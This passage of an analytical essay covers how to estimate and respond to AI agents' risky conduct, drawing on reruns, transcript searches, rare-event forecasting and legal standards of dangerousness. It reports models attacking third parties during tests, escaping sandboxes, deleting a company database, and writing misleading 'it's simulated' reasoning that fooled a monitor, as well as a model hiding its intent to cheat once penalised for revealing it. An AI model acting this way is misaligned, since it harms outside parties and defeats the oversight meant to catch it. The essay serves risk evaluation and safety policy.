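Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers more than the reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. That makes some sense for working out why a model acted as it did. But the reruns seem better for estimating how often it would do so again, since they record its actions and don't depend on its account of itself. Anthropic also looked for hidden beliefs in the models' internal computations, but considers what it found only weakly suggestive.

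A model's biased reasoning can also distort the measurement. An automated monitor at Anthropic flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the upload when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed it. The monitor had accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. A developer who classifies reruns with an automated grader, as Anthropic did, should therefore have it judge the commands separately from the model's explanation of them.

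Anthropic has not found a definite cause. Mythos 5 showed milder biased reasoning, such as breaking a rule because no test would check it, in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns from rewards, and in 2.0% late in that stage. This training therefore doesn't seem to have been steadily making the problem worse. Anthropic reports less biased reasoning in its newest models and suspects that changes to their training are responsible.

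### From a rerun rate to a rate for the whole task

A developer might take the 83% for the chance that Mythos 5 attacks somebody whenever it does a security exercise. But the figure applies only to sessions that have already reached a particular point. The chance for a whole task depends on how often a session gets there. If *h* stands for everything that has happened in a session up to the first decision about whether to attack, and no attack is possible without such a decision, then

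P(attack at that decision) = Σ over histories *h* of P(*h*) × P(attack | *h*)

Reruns from one point estimate P(attack | *h*), the probability of an attack, for a single history *h*. Suppose one session in 30 reaches the point that Anthropic used and no other history leads to an attack. The model would then attack in about 2.8% of sessions, even though it attacked in 83% of the reruns. More reruns from the same point would narrow the interval around the 83% but provide no information about other histories. Similarly, 100 tasks in one database count as a single trial of how an agent copes with that database's table names.

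Running whole tasks from the beginning would avoid this problem, but it takes far longer. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If an attack occurs in one session in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it, which means running the agent for at least 30,000 hours. If she resampled from a well-chosen decision point, she might see it within minutes. So resampling is a good way to study rare conduct in detail, as long as she separately estimates how often the situation arises.

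Starting just before a known attack can also mislead her, because an attack was probably more likely than usual after that particular history. To reduce this bias, the shop's developers could pick decision points at random from all sessions in which the agent faced a look-alike table, including those in which it did nothing wrong.

### Borrowed transcripts

The problem gets worse when an evaluator compares models. Anthropic tested whether its newer models were safer by having them continue the older models' recorded sessions from just before the harmful actions. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun of the Mythos 5 transcript but proceeded in nearly every rerun of the research model's transcript. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in roughly 75% to 85% of reruns on each of the three transcripts. An evaluator who had used only the Mythos 5 transcript would have concluded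 that Opus 5 was safer than Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic cautions that these tests may not reliably show how the new models would behave, because they begin with another model's actions and cover a single turn. A new model might never have made the earlier choices that led to the decision point, or it might follow a plan it would not have come up with itself. It might also find the other model's reasoning unfamiliar and become suspicious. These effects could raise or lower the rate, and nobody can tell by how much from the reruns alone.

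The transcripts also favour the new models. Anthropic had them because the older models misbehaved in them, so they contain situations in which those models behave worst. Mythos 5 was the least likely of nine models to hold back on its own transcript, but it held back more often than Opus 5 on the research model's. The same caution applies to the comparison of 83% for Mythos 5 with 0% to 13% for the others. A fairer comparison would also have Mythos 5 continue from points where the other models had misbehaved. Anthropic has since built simulated tests in which each model starts from scratch, and these also suggest that the newer models do better.

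### Reruns that the model recognises as simulations

In Anthropic's longer reruns, another Claude model made up the responses of the websites and programs. A model that concludes it is in a simulation is therefore right, and an attack on a simulated person harms nobody. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they were aware of the test.

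Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation. This seems right for Mythos 5, because during the incident it wrote that real people were simulated. If its belief that a target is simulated is unreliable, that belief can't serve as a safeguard. The recommendation would be less convincing for a model that had shown it could tell simulated targets from real ones.

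Good behaviour in a rerun should be interpreted with more caution. A model may hold back because it cares about the people it might harm, or because it suspects that researchers are watching. Only the first reason is likely to still apply when the model believes it is doing ordinary work. The shop's developers can make a rerun realistic more easily, since they can restore a full copy of their database and let the agent work on it with its usual tools. A copy of the public internet, with people who answer messages, is much harder to build.

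### Who runs the reruns

Anthropic and AISI both have a stake in the results, because Anthropic makes the model and AISI designed the test that let it reach the internet. Both have published some unfavorable information. Anthropic's September account is harsher on its models than its July account, and AISI lists its own mistakes. But an evaluator makes many choices in a rerun, such as the starting point, the edits and what counts as stopping, and each can change the rate. Anthropic says it is most confident in comparisons between conditions and less confident in any single percentage.

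Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of its four incidents, with an initial term of eight weeks. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI also intends to have METR review the UK incident. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI upload, so anyone can check the company's interpretation. But rerunning the situation requires access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected organisations.

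## Judging a deployed model after a harmless incident

An evaluator who can't rerun Mythos 5 has to rely on published figures, which differ widely. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. In September, it reported that Mythos 5 had done something severely harmful in 82% of runs of a simulated test based on such incidents. People can quote the first result to reassure the public or the second to alarm it, but neither measures the model's risk, because each depends on which runs Anthropic counted.

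### The reference class problem

A *reference class* is the group of cases used as the denominator of a rate. The difficulty of choosing among several reasonable groups is the *reference class problem*. In the invented figures, the same habit of deleting without checking appears in 10% of the shop agent's encounters with look-alike tables but in only about 0.2% of its tasks.

In July, the count was six runs with break-ins out of 141,006, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). That is about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a seventh run and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000, to about one in 69 million, although no model had become safer. Most of the extra transcripts gave a model little chance to attack anyone, since fewer than 2% of the 481 million showed signs of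 internet access.

The July rate also pools several models. Four of the six runs came from Opus 4.7, one from Mythos 5, and one from the unreleased research model.

The simulated test, or *replica*, uses a much narrower class. An automated auditor gives the model a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets, and simulates the internet around it. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, the rate of severe harm was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 75% to 88%, so chance explains almost none of the difference between the results of the replica and the July search.

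The two figures are compatible. Suppose an open internet connection, an unsolvable task and an unclear boundary occur together in one security test in 20,000. A model that attacks in 82% of such cases would attack in about one test in 24,400, which is close to the July rate. But the 20,000 is made up, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. It also thinks the replica's rates are probably too high for a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

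An evaluator deciding whether to give Mythos 5 a security exercise with an open connection and vague boundaries should start from the 82% figure. To estimate how many break-ins another 141,000 tests would have caused under the old arrangements, she should use the July rate, which gives about six. Anthropic has since changed those arrangements, so that forecast is out of date. A firm that wants the model to do its accounts can't estimate its risk from either figure.

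Anthropic built two other simulated scenarios, and the same models did very differently in them. One gave models ordinary coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their *sandbox*, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. The other was a simplified version of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

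| Share of runs with the harmful conduct | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise, severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% | 27% |
| Coding tasks, attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% | 70% |
| Simplified attack on Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even the ranking of the models changes. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its own chart puts the older Sonnet 4.6 higher. The zeros in the last row are informative because the test can detect the conduct. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

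The replica's rates also don't track the real incidents very well. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, yet it took a severely harmful action in only 22% of the simulated hacking exercises. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had higher rates, though neither took part in the incidents.

Before release, Mythos 5 scored about as well as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in Anthropic's behaviour tests. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 likewise reported no new concerning alignment properties. Those results and the later ones can all be accurate, because Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

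### What a search can miss

The *sensitivity* of a search is the share of real cases it finds. Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and one of the tests contained the January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then scanned all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

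If a search of the transcripts finds no further incidents, the upper limit on how many there could be depends on how reliably the search detects them. Suppose the transcripts contain an average of λ further incidents, and the search finds each one with probability *s*. The chance of finding none is about e^(−λ*s*), so the 95% upper limit on λ is about 3/*s*. That limit is three if the search is perfect, six if it finds half of the incidents, and 30 if it finds one in ten.

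Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its wider search found four, including the same three. The same method gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents in total, so none would be missing. But the estimate is based on only four cases, and Anthropic already knew about all of them when it ran the wider search. The method also assumes that an incident missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. Both searches relied on AI models, so both could miss an incident that such models tend to judge innocent, and the estimate would not change.

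Mythos 5's upload of the malicious package is that kind of incident. One of Anthropic's routine monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's written reasoning misled the monitor. The same monitor would have caught the research model's break-in, but only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. When given only the model's commands and their results, the monitor flagged nothing. The wider search found both cases, so it evidently works better than this monitor, at least on incidents Anthropic already knew about.

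Anthropic could measure the search's sensitivity by hiding 100 doctored transcripts among the real ones, some with persuasive false excuses, and counting how many the search finds. If it found 90, the upper limit would rise only from 3 to about 3.3. The result would still cover only transcripts that pass the first stage, which scans for signs of internet access. If an agent destroyed data on an isolated machine, its transcript might never reach the reviewer.

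Routine checks were even more limited before July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. If that sample had been one in 100, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad runs.

Victims also can't be relied on to notice an incident. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations in July, and neither had noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. We should therefore be careful about taking reassurance from the absence of known harm. Mother Jones relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most are not known to have caused tangible harm, but whether harm is known depends on who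 has looked for it. We also can't work out how often models do this without knowing the total number of runs.

### From test conditions to ordinary use

Anthropic ran the tests that led to its incidents without the filters it puts on released products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which block dangerous hacking requests, would have stopped all three July incidents. Another safeguard, the auto mode of the coding tool Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it runs. Anthropic found that auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

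Auto mode asks the user what to do after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, it would ask after about seven actions on average for Mythos 5 and about 3,100 for the research model. Denials surely come in clusters, so these figures are not predictions. But an evaluator who had tested auto mode only on the Mythos 5 transcript would have greatly overrated it.

The evaluator also has to check that the safeguard is switched on where the model is used. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. For those partners, the test conditions resemble ordinary use in the most important respect, the absence of these safeguards, so filters on other products are no reason to discount the incidents.

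Anthropic thinks this conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. That is plausible for the break-ins, because security tests reward persistence and developers run them many thousands of times. But the coding tasks in the sandbox scenario had nothing to do with hacking, and Mythos 5 still tried to get out in about 60% of runs. Like the hacking exercise, those tasks led to a dead end, which is also common in ordinary work. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the company's database after running into a credential mismatch.

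Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method from OpenAI that removes most of the clues:

1. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated grader counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour, and these rates become the forecast.
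4. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models in real use did. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster could get a high correlation just by assuming that rates would not change, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. In their main test, on GPT-5.4, they found no evidence that their method beat that assumption overall. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, however, its predictions were closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in eight of 11 categories.

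Forecasts of rare conduct can be far too low. In their largest error, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in a form of cheating called calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most such errors to differences between the replayed environment and the real one. Their main study excluded traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and examined replies one at a time. Early results with simulated tools are promising, but the method can't yet forecast how often an agent will delete a live database table on the 40th step of a job.

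### One in a million, a billion times a day

Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least about three replies in 100,000. In a service with a billion uses a day, misbehaviour just below that rate could occur almost 30,000 times a day. Even at a rate of one in a million, it would occur 1,000 times a day, and if one in 100 of those events did harm, ten people or companies would be harmed daily. A shop that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month would expect to see one such event, harmful or not, in 83 years. Its owner can therefore truthfully report that the agent has never caused trouble, even when the developer has a serious problem.

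An evaluator would need about three million trials, all free of risky conduct, to support a rate below one in a million, and even that rate might be too high at this scale. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to forecast rare conduct from much smaller samples.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a query which produces a safe answer today may have a small chance of producing a dangerous one tomorrow. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. Their method has three steps:

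1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set, for example by running it many times.
2. Take the ten highest values. Plot −ln(−ln *p*) for each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The theory of extreme values suggests that the points should lie roughly on a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

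Suppose the riskiest 1% of a developer's test databases each give the agent at least a 0.1% chance of deleting a live table, and the riskiest 0.1% give it at least a 1% chance. If this trend continues, each tenfold increase in the number of databases multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds, where *p* is the chance of a deletion in the riskiest database. The forecast is then 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 databases and about 13% for the worst of 100,000, and the developer can act on it before any customer loses data.

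The forecasts are rough but useful. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts came within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. They also tested whether models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. The average error was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the small sample made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what an agent does with real tools.

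*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rates of much rarer events. Its method alters the model so that it produces the event often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model produces the event in 10% of runs, and each of those runs is 100 million times less likely under the original model, the original rate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as repeatedly running the original model.

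The method is not yet ready for practical use on agents. Yang and colleagues tested it on small models, with events they could verify independently, such as particular words appearing. For the rarest events, typical worst-case errors were still more than a factor of ten. Each estimate also applies to only one fixed prompt, so the evaluator must still find out how often that prompt arises.

### Pausing, restoring and shelving

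Developers have to judge models before such methods mature. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, then restored it with monitoring. In September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. OpenAI based both decisions on what the models had done rather than on any harm to a customer.

The two decisions can be consistent even if the models' conduct was equally bad. Inside the company, OpenAI chooses the tasks, reads the transcripts and can stop a model quickly. After a public release, people use the model far more, in settings OpenAI doesn't control, so monitoring that is adequate for staff may not be enough. The stricter decision therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was the worse model.

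Anthropic also restricted some activities without withdrawing its models. It stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Some training environments stayed closed until a person could review them. Anthropic restarted the security tests once it had new rules for partners and a classifier that blocks escape attempts. Partners must now confirm that each exercise has a solution, and they must tell the model not to access the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. The new rules address particular causes of the incidents, which is a better reason to resume than a few weeks without an incident would be.

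Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it, one of which had practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable and suspected that the extra training made the model lazy, so Anthropic released the version without it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the training a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct. The small gap in scores didn't show that the two versions were equally safe, and the tests had never included the kind of situation in which the training would have mattered most.

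### The questions, in order

The shop's developers should start with what they can settle in minutes and leave the slow measurements until later.

1. Can the agent do it again today? It can, so they remove its permission to delete and save a copy of the session. They don't need to know why it happened to do this, and they can reverse it tomorrow.
2. What did the agent do, given what it knew? It deleted a live table against an instruction and without checking. If the log showed that it had asked a developer first and received approval, they could restore the permission and look at their own approval process instead.
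3. Why did no harm follow? The table happened to be unused, which was luck. If a reviewer had blocked the command, they would test the reviewer next.
4. How bad could the next case be? They look at `orders_2` and find out where the backups are. This comes before any estimate of frequency because it is quick, and because backups on the same volume would justify a restriction even at a low rate.
5. How often would the agent do it again? Reruns from the saved session give 60% for this situation. Reruns from a random sample of sessions with look-alike tables give the 10% in the earlier sum.
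6. How often does the situation arise, and where else does the model work? The shop can count its own tables. Only the developer of the model can answer for other customers, so the shop should report the deletion even though nothing broke.
7. Has it happened before? They search old logs for deletion commands, whatever explanation the agent gave at the time.
8. What would they use instead? Another model may be worse at this particular task, and a tired employee may delete the wrong table too.

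| Decision | Answers that justify it |
|---|---|
| Continue as before | The agent checked, or could reach nothing of value, and this holds wherever it works |
| Restrict | Luck or an untested safeguard prevented the harm, but a limit outside the model can prevent the serious cases |
| Withdraw | Serious harm is credible, the agent repeats the conduct, and nobody can show that any limit stops it |

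For the shop, these answers favor restricting the agent. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests letting agents carry out low-risk actions alone, but requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones and independent verification for high-risk ones. The agent could keep reading tables on its own and ask before renaming one. Deletions would go to a developer, who would independently check whether any program uses the table.

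A supplier with 100,000 customers might decide differently about the same conduct. It can't inspect every customer's backups, and some customers will ignore its advice. If it can't enforce a limit on deletions itself, withdrawing the feature may be the only way to stop the conduct.

### What overreacting costs

Suppose the agent's work is worth $6,000 a month to the shop, and that it costs $500 either to have someone review every deletion or to have a developer do the deletions by hand. The expected harm comes from the earlier figures.

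| | Value of the work | Cost of the measure | Expected harm from deletions | Net per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent unchanged | $6,000 | $0 | $24,000 | −$18,000 |
| Review each deletion | $6,000 | $500 | $2,400 | $3,100 |
| Remove permission to delete | $6,000 | $500 | $0 | $5,500 |
| Withdraw the agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Withdrawal is much better than doing nothing, but it throws away $5,500 a month compared with removing one permission.

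On the first morning, the developers don't yet know whether the agent is reckless. Suppose a careful agent would cause only $200 of expected harm a month. Removing its permission would then cost the shop $300 a month, whereas removing a reckless agent's permission would save $23,500. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the agent is reckless exceeds about 1.3%. Withdrawing the agent is better than leaving it unchanged only if that chance exceeds about 24%. So a single harmless incident can easily justify a cheap, reversible restriction without justifying withdrawal.

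Overreaction can also increase the risk. A company that dropped Opus 5 because of its 31% result in the hacking replica and went back to Sonnet 4.6 would see little change on that test, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox far more often on coding tasks. People will also stop reporting near misses if every report means their team loses a useful tool. Too many alarms are a problem as well. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed justified warnings about training environments as false positives, which kept faulty environments in use for longer.

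The developers should also decide in advance what would make them lift the restriction. They could run the agent on copies of databases with look-alike tables and count unchecked deletions. After 300 trials without one, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1%, a tenth of the original figure. The expected harm could still be as high as $2,400 a month, more than the $500 it costs to delete tables by hand. The two amounts are equal at a rate of about 0.2%, and it takes about 1,440 clean trials to support a limit that low. The count has to restart whenever the shop changes the model.

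## Conduct as the standard of dangerousness

The shop restricts its agent because of what the agent did, even though nobody was harmed. A regulator writing rules for thousands of companies, or a court deciding what a developer owes, needs a general standard for when a system counts as dangerous.

Under an *outcome-based standard*, a system counts as dangerous only once harm has occurred. Under a *conduct-based standard*, it counts as dangerous because of what it did, whether or not harm followed. Under a *capability-based standard*, it counts as dangerous because of what it can do, whether or not it has done it.

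| Standard | A case it judges well | A case it judges badly |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | An agent writes out drug doses in a layout that nurses misread. Nobody sees anything wrong with the layout until patients fall ill. | The agent that deleted `orders_old_2` keeps all its permissions because nothing broke. |
| Conduct-based | The same deletion leads to a restriction before the agent reaches `orders_2`. | An agent would delete live data whenever it got stuck, but it has only had easy tasks. It passes. |
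| Capability-based | A model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Its developer holds it back before anyone asks. | Two agents can both delete tables. One always checks first and the other never does, but they get the same rating. |

### How the law judges danger without harm

Courts and legislatures have long dealt with people and animals that have behaved dangerously without hurting anyone. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state criminal law. Under section 5.01, a person who intends a crime and takes a "substantial step" towards it is guilty of an attempt, even if the crime was impossible.

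Hawaii based its law on this section. The official commentary in Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt* explains that the aim is to identify people whose conduct reveals a dangerous disposition. A man who shoots a tree stump, mistaking it for a living person, is therefore guilty of attempted murder, although he endangered nobody. Jurors consider how much he has already done and ignore how close he came to succeeding.

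Judging someone dangerous from one act is a large inference, so prosecutors must prove that the person intended the crime, and the person's step toward it must strongly corroborate that intent. Lying in wait for the victim can be such a step. Recklessness is not enough. In the commentary's example, a reckless driver who kills someone may be guilty of manslaughter, but one who kills nobody is not guilty of attempted manslaughter.

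The law of attempt therefore fits the AI incidents of 2026 awkwardly. Mythos 5 did the reverse of the man with the stump, because it attacked real people and wrote that they were simulated. But the stump is a good analogy for reruns. If a model attacks a simulated person whom it takes for a real one, an evaluator learns something about its disposition even though nobody could have been hurt.

Section 211.2 of the Code, on reckless endangerment, fits the shop's agent better. It covers anyone who recklessly does something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* follows the same wording, while New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* requires a "substantial risk" of serious physical injury. The offence is creating the risk, so a jury needn't predict what the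 defendant will do next. The main protections against error are the high threshold of harm and the requirement that the defendant consciously disregarded the risk. Under the Code, jurors may presume recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if he believed it was unloaded. The agent that assumed `orders_old_2` was a test copy similarly failed to check its assumption, though it endangered data rather than a life.

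Rules about dogs are more openly predictive. At common law, an owner who knows that a dog is dangerous is liable if it injures someone, however careful the owner was. This is called the one-bite rule, but a lunge that hurt nobody can be enough to put the owner on notice. In California, officials can list a dog as potentially dangerous if its unprovoked behavior away from home has forced someone to take defensive action to avoid injury twice in 36 months. The owner is entitled to a hearing, and the dog comes off the list after 36 months without another such incident. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 also bans certain types, such as pit bull terriers, whatever the dog has done. Such a ban resembles a capability-based standard and has the same weakness, because it treats placid and savage dogs alike.

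Notice may matter for AI developers too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if someone sued it, but later defendants could not (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026). By the same reasoning, a developer that knows about a harmless deletion will find it harder to call the next one unforeseeable.

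Civil commitment, in which a court confines someone to a psychiatric hospital, has the strictest safeguards of these examples. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court in Wisconsin ruled that the state could commit a person as dangerous only if it showed an extreme likelihood of immediate harm, based on a recent overt act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm. The court also required a lawyer for the patient, proof beyond a reasonable doubt and consideration of less restrictive alternatives. The Supreme Court later vacated the judgment twice on procedural grounds, and in a separate 1979 case it accepted a lower standard of proof.

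Under *Lessard*, an overt act is necessary but not sufficient for confinement. This requirement prevents a court from confining someone on a diagnosis alone. Psychiatric predictions needed such a check. The psychologist John Monahan concluded in 1981 that at most one in three clinical predictions of violence came true, even among patients with a violent past.

The court demanded so much proof because the patient could lose her liberty. Removing the agent's permission to delete burdens the shop so little that even a small chance of recklessness justifies it. The legal examples are therefore a better guide to what kinds of protection to consider than to how much proof a developer needs before acting.

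### Blame, compensation and forecasts

The outcome of an act can matter to one judgement about it and be irrelevant to another. In 1976, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers on *moral luck*, which arises when we judge people partly for things they didn't control. In one of Nagel's examples, a lorry driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has been just as negligent but will hardly blame himself.

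Philosophers still disagree about whether the unlucky driver deserves more *blame*. Nagel thought we can't easily give up either the principle that luck shouldn't affect blame or our habit of letting it. Williams described a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, and argued that the driver would rightly feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and might want to make amends.

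*Compensation* depends on the outcome. Only the dead child's family has suffered a loss, because no child appeared on the other road.

A *forecast* of danger depends on the brakes, which are equally bad in both cases. The outcome could affect the forecast indirectly if the driver who killed a child were so shaken that he had his brakes repaired. A deployed model usually doesn't learn from an accident like this unless its developer retrains it. So someone can consistently believe that PocketOS is owed more than the shop, or even that its agent's developer is more to blame, and still expect the two agents to be equally dangerous tomorrow.

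### The argument for judging by conduct

The case for a conduct-based standard can be set out in four steps:

1. What a system does in a situation reflects its propensity to act that way there.
2. The propensity persists as long as the system and its situations stay similar.
3. Whether a risky act causes harm depends partly on chance, meaning facts that the system neither controls nor checks.
4. Therefore, conduct on one occasion predicts future harm better than the outcome of that occasion does.

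The first premise is true, but a single act is only one sample of a system's conduct. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 usually repeated its attack, but the research model rarely repeated its decision to stop. An evaluator who saw each act once and took it as typical would have been right about Mythos 5 and badly wrong about the research model.

The second premise is more likely to hold for AI models than for people, because a model doesn't grow up or calm down between sessions, and copies with the same settings share the same propensities. But the situations do have to be similar. Mythos 5 usually did something severely harmful in the simulated hacking exercise but never carried out the simplified attack on Hugging Face.

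The third premise is true of the shop's agent, which didn't check whether anyone used the table. It would be wrong about an agent that had checked, because that agent would be partly responsible for the harmless result.

The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that systems differ more in how often they take the risk than in how often the risk turns out badly. This is plausible for agents that differ in whether they check at all, but an evaluator should verify it before ignoring outcomes.

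The argument also leaves open how much risky conduct should trigger each response. The two invented models from earlier act riskily on 50% and 0.5% of occasions, and one in five of their risky acts causes harm. If a regulator withdraws an agent after its first risky act, only one dangerous agent in five will have done damage by then, whereas every dangerous agent it withdraws will have done damage if it waits for harm.

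The stricter rule also catches many of the safer agents. Over 200 occasions, a safer agent has a 63% chance of acting riskily at least once, compared with an 18% chance of causing harm. California's rule for dogs suggests a compromise. If the regulator waits for two risky acts within ten occasions, it will catch about 99% of the dangerous agents in the first ten occasions and only about 0.1% of the safer ones. However, 36% of the dangerous agents it catches will have caused harm first. So it makes sense to place light restrictions on an agent after one risky act, and to withdraw it only after a second act or a high rate of risky acts in reruns.

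### Objections to judging by conduct

An agent can break a rule without endangering anyone, for example by using American spelling after someone told it to use British spelling. Conduct can also be dangerous when no rule forbids it. Anthropic had not forbidden Claude Haiku 4.5 to submit forms, but inventing evidence about a murder was clearly risky. A conduct-based standard should therefore depend on the harm that the conduct could have caused, as New York's endangerment law does.

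Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes holding AI systems to the standard that American courts apply to people, which is what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. A reasonable person is more careful than an average one, who may occasionally text while driving. At the shop, a reasonable administrator would have checked the table before deleting it. But this standard is less predictable than a fixed rule like a speed limit, so a developer may not know in advance what counts as a violation.

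A dangerous system may behave well until conditions change. Nagel imagined a man who led a quiet life in Argentina but would have become a concentration camp officer had he stayed in Germany. An agent may likewise have a clean record only because it has never faced a task it couldn't finish. Evaluators who judge a system by its conduct can identify a dangerous propensity once the system acts on it, but good conduct tells them little about untested situations. They can test more situations, including dead ends and long sessions, but they will still miss some. For harms too severe to risk even once, they need a standard that they can apply before any bad conduct occurs.

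Training can make a model's good conduct in tests harder to interpret. If a developer trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, the model may have learned to behave well in general, or only when its misconduct would be noticed. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. Developers therefore have reason to keep some tests out of training and to judge a model's actions separately from its written reasoning. Waiting for harm wouldn't avoid the problem, because a developer could just as easily train away the small harms that people notice.

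Conduct also depends on the tools and instructions that a system receives. The shop's agent could not have deleted anything without permission to delete, and several of the year's attacks began with tasks that had no permitted solution. The rules on dogs again offer a partial answer, because officials don't count a bite that the victim provoked. But they would hardly excuse a dog that attacks whenever a child runs past, since children often run. Similarly, an impossible task is a weak excuse if ordinary users often set such tasks. The judgement should cover the model together with its tools and instructions, and reruns with different settings can show which of these to change.

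Finally, penalties may discourage disclosure. Victims may not notice an incident, so regulators depend on companies to report their own. Suppose a company faces a $1 million fine for reporting an incident and would be caught one time in ten if it kept quiet. If it cares only about money, it will report only if the fine for concealment is more than $10 million. Regulators could instead lower the penalty for incidents that companies report themselves. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a program run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty. A regulator could treat AI developers the same way and still restrict the AI system, because the restriction protects the public and doesn't depend on anyone being at fault.

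### Capability thresholds

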